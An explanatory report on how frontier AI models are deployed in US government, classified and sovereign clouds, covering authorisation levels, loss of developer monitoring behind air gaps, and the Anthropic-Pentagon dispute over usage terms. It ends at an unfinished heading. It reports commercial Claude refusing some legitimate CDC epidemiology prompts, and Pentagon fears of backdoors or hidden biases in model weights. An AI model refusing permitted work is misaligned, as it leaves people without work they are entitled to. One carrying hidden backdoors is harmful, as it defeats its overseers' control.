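# Frontier AI models in government, classified and sovereign clouds: usage terms, monitoring and enforcement

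## What are government, classified and sovereign clouds, and who runs what in them?

A government cloud is a separate part of a commercial cloud that its provider reserves for public bodies and approved contractors. Microsoft's Azure Government and Amazon's AWS GovCloud are the best-known American examples. A classified cloud is a cloud region that is approved to hold secret or top-secret data and has no link to the public internet. In a sovereign cloud, a particular state or firms subject to its law control the data, staff or operations. All three now host frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Officials use these models for work ranging from summarising reports to analysing foreign intelligence.

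A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus the software that runs them on specialised chips. Ordinary customers have no access to that file. They send a prompt over the internet to somebody else's data centre, where the model computes an answer and returns it. Whoever runs the data centre can keep a copy of the exchange, look for signs of abuse and refuse further requests. Once a copy of the weights is inside a closed military network, the company that trained the model may be unable to do any of this. How much control it loses depends on the grade of cloud and on who runs each part of it.

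### The American ladder

To sell a cloud service to federal agencies, a provider first has to take it through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). The program sets security baselines, relies on accredited outside assessors to check services against them, and lets one agency reuse another's review work. The strictest baseline, FedRAMP High, covers only unclassified data.

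The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, called the Department of War in government documents since September 2025) adds its own grading system, the Impact Levels (ILs). The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which decides which clouds the military may use, sets out the rules in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

| Level | Data | Who may share the infrastructure | Usual way in |
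|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and low-sensitivity unclassified data | Anyone, commercial customers included | The internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | Mainly US public bodies and the firms that support them, with strong software separation | For most military users, the Pentagon's unclassified network |
| IL5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Federal tenants, on hardware physically separate from everyone else's | As for IL4 |
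| IL6 | Classified information up to secret | Federal tenants with secret missions, in a closed installation | The Pentagon's secret network or other approved circuits |

(The Pentagon merged levels 1 and 3 into their neighbours years ago.) IL4 normally builds on the FedRAMP Moderate baseline, and IL5 and IL6 build on FedRAMP High, each with extra military controls. A FedRAMP High service does not automatically have IL5 approval, and DISA warns against treating an Impact Level as a FedRAMP grade, though people in the industry sometimes confuse the two schemes. Approval can also come with conditions for the customer. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*, for instance, requires military users at IL5 to use Assured Workloads, a Google set-up for regulated data, and to buy one of the company's higher tiers of support.

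The biggest jump in requirements is from IL5 to IL6. At IL6, DISA requires dedicated infrastructure in a facility approved for classified work. The computing, storage and management plane (the systems the operator uses to administer the cloud) must together form a closed, self-contained enclave. Only a company under contract to a federal department or agency can supply one. DISA still expects the infrastructure to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial cloud, which presumably makes it easier to move a model from one to the other.

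The US government classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret, according to the German broadcaster DW. DISA's guide goes only as far as secret, so it has no Impact Level for top secret. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release on deals with eight technology companies, nevertheless mentions "IL6" and "IL7" networks, without defining IL7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes IL7 as "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". That presumably means top secret, but it is unclear whether the term also covers the more tightly held compartments within top secret.

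DISA grants a "provisional authorisation" to a particular service, never to a company as a whole, and can revoke it. An AI service that runs on another firm's servers inherits their security standing, good or bad, but DISA still has to assess the service separately. After that, the official responsible for the individual military system must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before the system can operate.

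None of this guarantees that a model described as "available in the government cloud" runs there. When Microsoft first offered OpenAI's GPT-4 to Azure Government customers, the model stayed in the commercial cloud. An agency's application and stored data remained in the government cloud, but each prompt travelled over Microsoft's private, encrypted network to the commercial cloud, and the answer came back the same way. Microsoft no longer uses this design.

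### What an air gap is

An air-gapped system has no network connection to outside systems, including the internet and the provider's ordinary data centres. Its servers stand in a guarded building, but it can have many users in many places. Users of an IL6 cloud, for example, reach it over SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret traffic. DISA also has a reference design in which the operator manages an IL6 cloud from off military premises.

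Cloud software normally relies on an internet connection to fetch patches, check licences and send error reports to its maker. Behind an air gap, each of these functions needs a local substitute or stops. New software typically arrives after malware scans and sign-off from an authorised person. Staff carry it in on approved media, or send it through a one-way link or a guard device that inspects whatever passes. Getting anything out is harder. A record of what analysts asked a model on a secret network is likely to be secret itself, and a reviewer has to establish that it reveals nothing secret before it can leave. For a developer that wants to know how people use its model, this review may be as much of an obstacle as the lack of a connection.

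Staff who work inside a classified cloud must hold security clearances, and so must their employer. Anthropic got its top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A facility clearance lets a company support classified projects but does not entitle its employees to read everything in them.

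### Sovereign clouds

Governments outside the United States often worry about the provider's home government. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are American companies, and American law can compel them to hand over data they control abroad. Foreign governments may also fear that the US government could order a provider to cut them off. The Pentagon has a similar concern about other countries' laws. DISA requires military data to stay in facilities under exclusive US jurisdiction, and tells contracting staff to check that a provider's terms do not bring the data under another country's law.

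Vendors sell at least three different things under the name "sovereign cloud". In one, the provider-run region, an American company builds separate data centres in the country or bloc they serve and operates them itself, usually through a local subsidiary with resident staff. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud in Germany is one example. The operation must follow local rules, but the parent company is still American and its engineers write the software.

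In a partner-run region, a local firm operates the data centres and licenses the American company's technology. Bleu, a French joint venture of Orange and Capgemini, does this with Microsoft's cloud. The partner controls accounts and access day to day, but the American company keeps some leverage because the partner depends on it for new versions and repairs.

A disconnected installation runs on the customer's own premises with no link to the provider. Google sells one, the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud. Such an installation is technically similar to an American classified cloud, and it limits what the provider can see and control remotely in the same way, whether or not the data is classified. A buyer or developer who knows only that a cloud is "sovereign" therefore knows very little about who could notice or stop misuse of a model.

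### Developer, operator, integrator, agency

Four parties are usually involved in supplying and using a model. The developer trains the model. The cloud operator runs the data centres and the service that gives people access to it. An integrator builds the model into a product for a particular job, and the agency's staff use that product. Breaking Defense reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, came onto the Pentagon's classified networks as part of the Maven toolkit from Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. One company can fill two of these roles, as Google does by training models and running a cloud. Anthropic runs no government cloud and has worked in those clouds through partners' platforms.

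The developer keeps the original weights. A working copy is stored on the cloud operator's infrastructure, or on the customer's in a disconnected installation. Agency staff usually use the model through a service, without handling the weights file.

Ownership of logs depends on their kind. By DISA's default, the Pentagon owns whatever its users put into a cloud service or create there, which on a natural reading includes prompts and answers. It also owns any logs the operator makes for it under the contract. The operator owns the logs it needs to run the service, which cover billing, capacity and signs of malicious activity. The operator may use military data only as its contract allows, and must not mine it for other purposes. DISA also wants the military customer to hold the encryption keys for stored data wherever possible, so that the operator's employees cannot easily read it. A developer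 that is not also the operator would need a separate agreement to see any of these records.

An agency can contract directly with a developer, as the Pentagon did in July 2025 when it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Often, though, the agency's contract is with an integrator or a cloud operator, which has its own contract with the developer. The Pentagon's platform partners, for example, had agreed to the usage policy for Claude's military work. The Pentagon's security rules pass down from the prime contractor to its subcontractors, while the developer's restrictions on use pass up through the same companies to the agency. The parties at each step could interpret the terms differently.

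### How a model gets into a classified region

The fullest public description of the route comes from a lawsuit Anthropic filed after the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk in early 2026. This formal finding lets an agency exclude a supplier from certain procurements on security grounds. The Pentagon made the designation after Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California adopted an account of the route based mainly on declarations from Anthropic's side, which the government did not rebut on the technical points.

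Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor and has no further part in deploying it. To reach an air-gapped region, the model file must then go through a controlled transfer, like any other software.

Next, the cloud operators and the Pentagon test the model's security and evaluate its behaviour. Evaluators give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with baselines for the model and with human responses. Anthropic responds to feedback and requests but does not perform or supervise this work. If the results satisfy the Pentagon, the model gets approval for operational use. The service it runs in needs its own authorisation. Claude had FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 approval from June 2025. These approvals cover only unclassified work, and a secret or top-secret region requires separate permission.

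The model does not change while in use or learn from the prompts it receives. Anthropic cannot read those prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Improving the model means training a new one rather than patching it like ordinary software, and the new model replaces the old one only after further testing. DISA also requires cloud operators to give 30 days' notice of any significant change to a service, and it can revoke an authorisation if an operator makes a risky change without approval. Whether a new model counts as a significant change depends on the service, but operators have an incentive to replace models rarely and with notice.

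The government saw the same arrangement as a danger. In a March 2026 memorandum, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also feared that the military would be running a black box with hidden biases or backdoors, controlled by a hostile company. The California court found nothing in the government's record to explain how Anthropic could reach a deployed model, and by then the government had backed away from that part of its case. The fear of hidden biases is harder to dismiss, because training can put a bias into the weights before delivery, without any remote access. Customers can protect themselves only by testing, which finds what testers think to look for. The government conceded, however, that Claude is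 no riskier in this respect than any other developer's model.

The courts have split over the designation itself. The California court struck it down on 27 August 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the government's action in a parallel case a month later, holding that the Secretary of Defense had acted reasonably in judging Claude a supply chain risk. The majority reasoned that balancing the risks of a new technology is part of the Secretary's job, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October.

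### What each step up can take away

A developer can limit how customers use its model in several ways. The usage policy is its contractual list of permitted and forbidden uses. The safety stack is the set of technical safeguards around the model, such as classifiers, which are programs that score prompts and answers and can block them. Abuse monitoring is the review of prompts and answers, by software or people, to find breaches of the terms. Training also makes the model tend to refuse certain requests, and because this tendency is part of the weights, it is present wherever the model runs.

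In an ordinary commercial service, all of these work together, so the developer or the host can see a suspicious pattern, block a request as it arrives and close the account. This affects government users too. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A safeguard meant to stop someone planning a poisoning can also obstruct an epidemiologist's work, which is part of why governments ask for something different.

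A government cloud keeps its network connection to the developer but may have less oversight. For the early Azure Government design, Microsoft recommended that agencies apply to change the content filters and to stop the logging of their prompts in its commercial cloud. A classified cloud also removes the connection to the developer. Claude Gov, the version that Anthropic makes for national security customers, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The contract still banned mass surveillance, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the ban.

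How much monitoring is lost is partly a choice. An operator could run a full set of classifiers inside an air-gapped region and have cleared staff review what the classifiers flag. But those staff would work for the operator, the integrator or the agency, under rules the agency had accepted, and it is the agency's conduct that the developer's terms are supposed to limit.

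## Which frontier models run in these clouds today?

By September 2026 the US military was using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, the developer of Grok. It had almost finished removing Anthropic's Claude, the first frontier model on its classified networks, from those networks. It is much harder to establish which version of a model runs in which cloud, partly because announcements do not clearly distinguish authorisation, availability and use, which can be a year apart. A service is authorised when it has security approval for data up to a given level, available when it is running where staff can reach it, and in use only when people do real work with it. Some companies have announced deals before reaching any of these stages.

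### The first deployments, 2024 to early 2026

Government customers first got OpenAI's models through Microsoft, by sending prompts from Azure Government to the commercial cloud. In May 2024, Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies. In April 2025, it announced that its OpenAI service had approval for every level of US government data, including top secret. Google announced the same month that the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud had secret and top-secret approval, and that its Gemini models would run there.

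In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced that defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software, on Amazon's cloud, at IL6. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025, also through partners' platforms, according to undisputed evidence from Anthropic that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

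Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes Anthropic as the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, in late 2024. Given what Microsoft had done that May, this can be true only if it excludes the intelligence agencies' cloud and covers just the Pentagon's own networks.

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon began contracting directly with developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each received an award worth up to $200 million for "frontier AI projects", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). OpenAI received its award in June and the other three received theirs in July. The $200 million is a ceiling, so it does not show how much the Pentagon spent with each company. None of the awards by itself put a model on a classified network.

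In February 2026 ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were still limited to unclassified settings at the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. Yet OpenAI's and Google's models had each had a route through a cloud with top-secret approval for about ten months. Any use of GPT-4 in Microsoft's top-secret region by agencies such as the CIA is a separate matter and is not public. A senior administration official told Axios that the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications. Palantir may matter as much as the quality of the models, because it brought Claude into software that military staff already used. An analyst can do little with an approved model in an approved cloud until someone connects it to the analyst's data.

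Accounts of what Claude did there differ in emphasis. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that it worked more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. She said it ran on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. That software included Palantir's Maven. McNamee's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites a Washington Post report that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, was supplying real-time targeting and ranking targets for operations in Iran. Axios also reported that the military had used Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. These accounts are compatible, because a system that helps rank targets can affect who is hit even if a person gives the order.

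### GenAI.mil

Far more people use AI on the Pentagon's unclassified systems. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a web portal for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It handles data up to IL5, which excludes classified information. Google's Gemini for Government was the first model on the portal, and officials promised that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow.

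ChatGPT and Grok took almost nine months to reach GenAI.mil. In June 2026, ChatGPT was due in "early July" (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*), but it went live on 31 August, together with Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Claude was never added. Talks about adding it began in the autumn of 2025, and it was during these talks that the Pentagon first told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on use.

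OpenAI's product, ChatGPT Mil, offers chat, file uploads, project folders and custom versions of the assistant for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. The Grok product is Grok for Government, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'*. Its supplier, Starshield AI, belongs to SpaceX, which now owns xAI, so the Pentagon named SpaceX rather than xAI in its 2026 announcements.

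The War Department said more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil by 1 May 2026. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million by early July. These were all Gemini users, because Gemini was still the only model family on the portal. The totals count everyone who has ever tried it. The department also reported "tens of millions" of prompts in the first five months. Even 90 million would be only about 70 per person, or roughly one every two days. Some staff presumably use it all day, and many must have tried it a few times and stopped.

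The department also counted "hundreds of thousands of agents" on the platform by May. An agent usually means a model that carries out a task in several steps, with access to other software. But in September one official with access to GenAI.mil complained that it could not be connected to an email inbox and had no API, the interface that lets other programs call a model. "I can't build agents," the official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The Pentagon was training sailors to build agents on the platform that July, so the department and the official probably use the word differently. Many of the department's agents may be saved sets of instructions for a chatbot, which the official would not have counted. The distinction matters for safety because a model that can only answer in a chat window has far fewer ways to cause harm.

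### The agreements with eight companies

OpenAI was the first of Anthropic's rivals to get a deal for classified work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it late on 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). By mid-March, Under Secretary Emil Michael had told reporters that OpenAI's models had been running for a few weeks and that Gemini would be next, according to Breaking Defense.

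On 1 May the War Department announced the agreements covering its IL6 and "IL7" networks. Its announcement now lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some reports list only seven because the Pentagon added Oracle later that day, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

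Not all of the eight companies bring new frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are involved largely as cloud operators, while OpenAI, Google and SpaceX bring proprietary models. Nvidia makes most of the chips that such models run on and also publishes its own models. Reflection is a start-up that develops open-weight models, which customers can download and run themselves. Michael told CNBC that open-source models were a new effort for the department and that it wanted several "different paths" to AI. Open-weight models are attractive after the quarrel with Anthropic because the military needs little further cooperation from the developer once it has a copy.

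The announcement does not specify which models run in which clouds, so OpenAI's models could be reaching classified users through Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle or some combination of them. OpenAI's direct agreement with the Pentagon means that Azure is no longer its only commercial route into classified work.

The announcement is also written in the future tense (the companies "will provide resources" for deployment). DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight already had authorisation for classified networks or some were still on an expedited path to it, and Pentagon spokespeople did not respond to its questions. The announcement is therefore weak evidence that the companies' products were running, though it is good evidence that the companies signed.

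The best evidence of use came in September, when Michael told reporters that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". So people were using both ChatGPT and Grok on a classified system by then. Michael was not reported as saying that Gemini was in use there, though he had said in March that it would be next.

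Michael also had a reason for wanting several suppliers that did not depend on the dispute: he told Vincent that if the Pentagon's only model had come from a company that fell behind, the military would have been stuck with it. Kahn welcomed the change too. She told DefenseScoop that people who can compare several models' answers learn sooner that the models fail in different ways, though she thought the Pentagon would also have to train them not to over-trust AI. Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026) reports Michael's promise never to repeat the arrangement. Anthropic had leverage over its restrictions partly because the Pentagon had no other model on its classified networks, and the next developer to insist on a restriction will not have that leverage.

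### Taking Claude out

On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. Many civilian agencies stopped within days. GSA immediately suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, the AI service it runs for other agencies. The Department of Homeland Security's leadership called for firewall blocks, and by the end of the following week the Treasury had no Anthropic models in its systems. These details come from agency records that the government had to produce in the California court. An agency that uses a model online can presumably block it much as it would block a website.

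In a memorandum of 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks, and from the lists through which the military buys technology. The restriction was also to be added to contractors' current and future contracts. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on what to do where Anthropic-assisted work was already embedded in what they sold.

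Installing a new model on a classified network is easier than the other work needed to replace the old one. Someone close to Palantir told Scientific American that it is "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". But the new model must first pass its own security reviews, and Kahn said that at the Pentagon even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months". Staff must then disconnect Claude from each tool that calls it and connect the replacement. Instructions refined on Claude for months may work badly on another model. Users also know which of Claude's answers need a second look, and Kahn worried that at first they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. The people who had built the most elaborate workflows around Claude had the most to redo.

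Officials gave very different forecasts of how hard Claude would be to replace. In February the official who spoke to Axios conceded that replacing it quickly would be difficult. A month later, MeriTalk's *DOD CTO Predicts Minimal Disruption in Anthropic Exit* reported that Michael expected minimal disruption, and he told Breaking Defense that the four leading models were largely interchangeable. That same month Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Michael and Stanley may both have been right, since a model can run on a network for some time before anyone trusts it with an operation.

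The litigation did not stop the removal. The California court's injunction of 26 March suspended the government's measures against Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers by lawful means. A second designation, made under a different law, stayed in force, and the appeals court in Washington later upheld it.

The exact date of the deadline is not entirely clear. Counting 180 days from 5 March gives 1 September. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products by that date, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), a report from Taiwan based on a leaked memo. But the report describes the laboratory's date as earlier than the Pentagon's, so either the Pentagon was counting from a later day or the report is mistaken.

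On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move was complete. He said Palantir's work, including Maven, had switched "months ago", and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. By his estimate, roughly a tenth of the classified work that had depended on Claude still did so nine days after 1 September. He did not identify the systems or explain whether he was counting systems, users or volume of work. No public evidence confirms that the last Claude deployment ended on time.

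Even so, the Pentagon replaced most of an embedded model within about six months, during military operations. This supports Michael's forecast over the February official's, at least on speed. There is much less evidence on quality. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he is hardly a neutral judge of whether the replacement is better, and he offered no measurements. One official told Vincent about paying for Claude privately and doing in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. That account doesn't settle the question of quality either, because the official was comparing a full commercial product with GenAI.mil, a restricted portal that had never offered Claude.

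### Mythos

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government were taking up Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 along with Project Glasswing, a programme to use it for defensive cybersecurity. Any government would benefit from finding software flaws before attackers do, but the same skill can help attackers. According to MeriTalk, Michael called Mythos a separate matter from the removal of Claude and a more urgent one, while insisting that Anthropic would not be a vendor to his department.

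Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing Mythos outside the company, and later gave government partners access. According to news reports that Anthropic submitted to the California court, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were beginning to deploy the model in about April. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services only weeks earlier. The White House budget office was reportedly setting up procedures for other agencies to follow. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so on its face the removal memorandum covered it.

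The court saw this as hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, and noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain it. Two explanations seem possible, though the government put neither to the court. An agency could run Mythos on copies of software in an isolated test system, where a hidden fault would do less damage than in a system that helps choose targets. It might also judge the risk worth taking for a capability it could not get elsewhere. It is not public which cloud the NSA used, whether the model handled classified data, or whether the work went beyond a trial.

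### The position in December 2026

The table lists each model's approvals separately from its known uses. Its newest evidence dates from September 2026, so it may omit later replacements or contracts.

| Model family | Cloud | Highest data level | Status | Contract route | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT models | Azure Government and Microsoft's secret and top-secret regions | Top secret | Authorised; current extent of use not public | Through Microsoft | Microsoft's April 2025 announcement |
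| OpenAI's GPT models | Classified networks, including Maven; operator not public | Classified, exact level not public | In use | OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon; Palantir for Maven | Vincent; Bloomberg Government |
| ChatGPT Mil | GenAI.mil | IL5 | Available since 31 August 2026 | Pentagon platform | Vincent |
| Gemini for Government | GenAI.mil | IL5 | In use since December 2025 | Google Cloud, on the Pentagon platform | Vincent; Kelley |
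| Gemini | Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped | Top secret | Cloud authorised; Pentagon use not confirmed | Google's agreement with the Pentagon | Google's April 2025 announcement; War Department |
| Grok for Government | GenAI.mil | IL5 | Available since 31 August 2026 | Pentagon platform, through Starshield AI | Vincent; TechRadar |
| Grok | Maven; operator not public | Classified, exact level not public | In use | SpaceX's agreement with the Pentagon; Palantir for Maven | Vincent; War Department |
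| Claude, including Claude Gov | Partner platforms, including Palantir's on AWS | At least secret | About 90% of the classified move complete by 10 September 2026 | Mainly through Palantir | California court; Vincent |
| Mythos | Not public | Not public | Reported in use at the NSA and NASA, April 2026 | Access from Anthropic | California court |
| Nvidia's and Reflection's models | Classified networks; operator not public | IL6 and "IL7" planned | Agreement signed; use not confirmed | Agreements with the Pentagon | War Department |

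The entries for OpenAI and Grok on Maven depend heavily on what Michael told reporters. He is well placed to know, but he also has an interest in showing that the military can manage without Anthropic. The evidence for GenAI.mil includes launch announcements, user counts and complaints from people who have tried it.

The largest gap in public information is which model versions are deployed. Michael spoke of "newer versions" of ChatGPT without naming one. Because each new model needs its own transfer, testing and approval, the copy on a classified network may be well behind the one the public uses. Outsiders need to know the version to find out how a deployed model behaves or which safeguards its developer trained into it.

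## What may a government customer do under the developers' usage terms?

OpenAI, Google and xAI have agreed that the Pentagon may use their models for anything the law allows. Anthropic refused because it wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. OpenAI and Google say they rule out much the same uses, and their agreements mention them. That wording matters only if it prohibits something the law would otherwise permit, and judging whether it does is partly guesswork because no complete agreement is public.

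### Anthropic's two policies

Anthropic has a public usage policy for ordinary customers and a looser one for military work. The public policy's bans include weapons development, hacking and many kinds of surveillance. By January 2026, the version that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted let users analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations (attacks on an adversary's computer systems) and do some kinds of intelligence collection. It had always kept the two bans. Anthropic has not published this version, but its staff described the terms in declarations that the government did not dispute and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted.

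The bans were narrower than the public dispute made them sound. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described fully autonomous weapons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" in choosing and attacking targets. Under that definition, an officer could have Claude rank targets as long as a person decided on each strike. The surveillance ban covered only bulk surveillance of Americans. It left the military free to use Claude to spy on foreigners and, on its face, to follow a single American suspect with a warrant.

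Amodei wrote that, as far as Anthropic knew, neither ban had delayed the military's adoption of Claude. The California court found that, before the dispute, the Pentagon had not regarded the restrictions as a security risk.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In the GenAI.mil talks of autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic make Claude available to the department, its contractors and its subcontractors "for all lawful uses". Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier in his artificial intelligence strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

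Other parts of the memorandum, which is public in full, affect what the clause means. Hegseth told staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being how reliably a model does what people intend. He created a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and listed testing among the areas where he wanted obstacles removed. He also ordered the department's AI office to bring existing guidance into line with the memorandum. A contract limited only by the department's own policies therefore relies on rules that Hegseth had already ordered his staff to revise.

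An any-lawful-use clause removes the developer's list of forbidden uses, so the only remaining test is whether a use is lawful. The government's own lawyers make that judgment first.

For unclassified work, the clause may matter little. Axios's *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* quotes one source: "People are going to use this thing to make their PowerPoint slides." Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reported that Google and xAI accepted the clause for GenAI.mil and removed some restrictions from the models themselves. It reported that OpenAI also accepted the clause but offered the same ChatGPT that everyone else gets, with the usual guardrails. Axios reported that all three companies had agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users. The two accounts conflict on OpenAI, and neither necessarily describes ChatGPT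 Mil, which reached GenAI.mil only in August.

Semafor's version shows that a customer can have a contractual right to use a model for every lawful purpose, but the model can still refuse to help.

### The talks

Between December 2025 and early March 2026, Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael argued over the clause by email and exchanged draft contract language. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop the two bans.

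On surveillance, Anthropic argued that the law is out of date. Amodei wrote that under current law the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless on its own, but a capable model can assemble them into a picture of someone's life, and can do so for the whole population at once. If that is legal, a promise to use Claude only lawfully does not protect against it. According to the California court, Anthropic also told the Pentagon that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

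Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. Amodei accepted that they "may prove critical for our national defense" one day, but thought today's models made too many mistakes to run them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them, but said it had not accepted. In an email of 15 January, he presented the proposed guardrails as based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and not meant to second-guess the military's expertise in its own operations.

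The government's objection began with the vagueness of the two categories. A senior official told Axios that there was considerable grey area around both, and that the Pentagon could not work with a supplier if it had to negotiate individual uses or if Claude might unexpectedly block one. Axios raised the example of an autonomous weapon that can take down a drone swarm almost instantly. On Amodei's definition this is a fully autonomous weapon, because no person approves each shot. Under the usage policy's phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" it might be allowed, since the targets have nobody in them. A commander would want to know which before the swarm arrived. (The same weapon might also fire on a passing airliner, which is the kind of mistake Anthropic was worried about.)

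Hegseth also objected on principle. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and said that those decisions belong to the president and the American people. The language was overheated, but the underlying point is reasonable, and some critics of military AI share it. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI engineer who is chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, called it worrying that private corporations make determinations in warfare "that are ultimately state obligations". She objected to companies loosening the limits as well as tightening them.

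Michael alleged in his memorandum justifying the supply chain risk designation that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in the "operational decision chain". He explained this in a declaration of 24 March, after Anthropic had sued, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of the red lines.

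The California court was not persuaded. It found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond the usage policy, and it read Michael's account as an offer to permit exceptions. Amodei said that Anthropic had never tried to limit the military's use of Claude "in an ad hoc manner". Even if Michael's account is accurate, the call would have been needed only for uses that the contract otherwise forbade, so Anthropic was offering the military more freedom than a flat ban would. But if an officer had needed an exception during an attack, a company executive would have been part of the decision. A list of exceptions agreed in advance would have answered much of this objection.

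Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but added that the Pentagon had other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", and threatened either to designate the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

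The two sides may have been closer to agreement than this suggests. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here", but no deal followed.

### OpenAI's agreement

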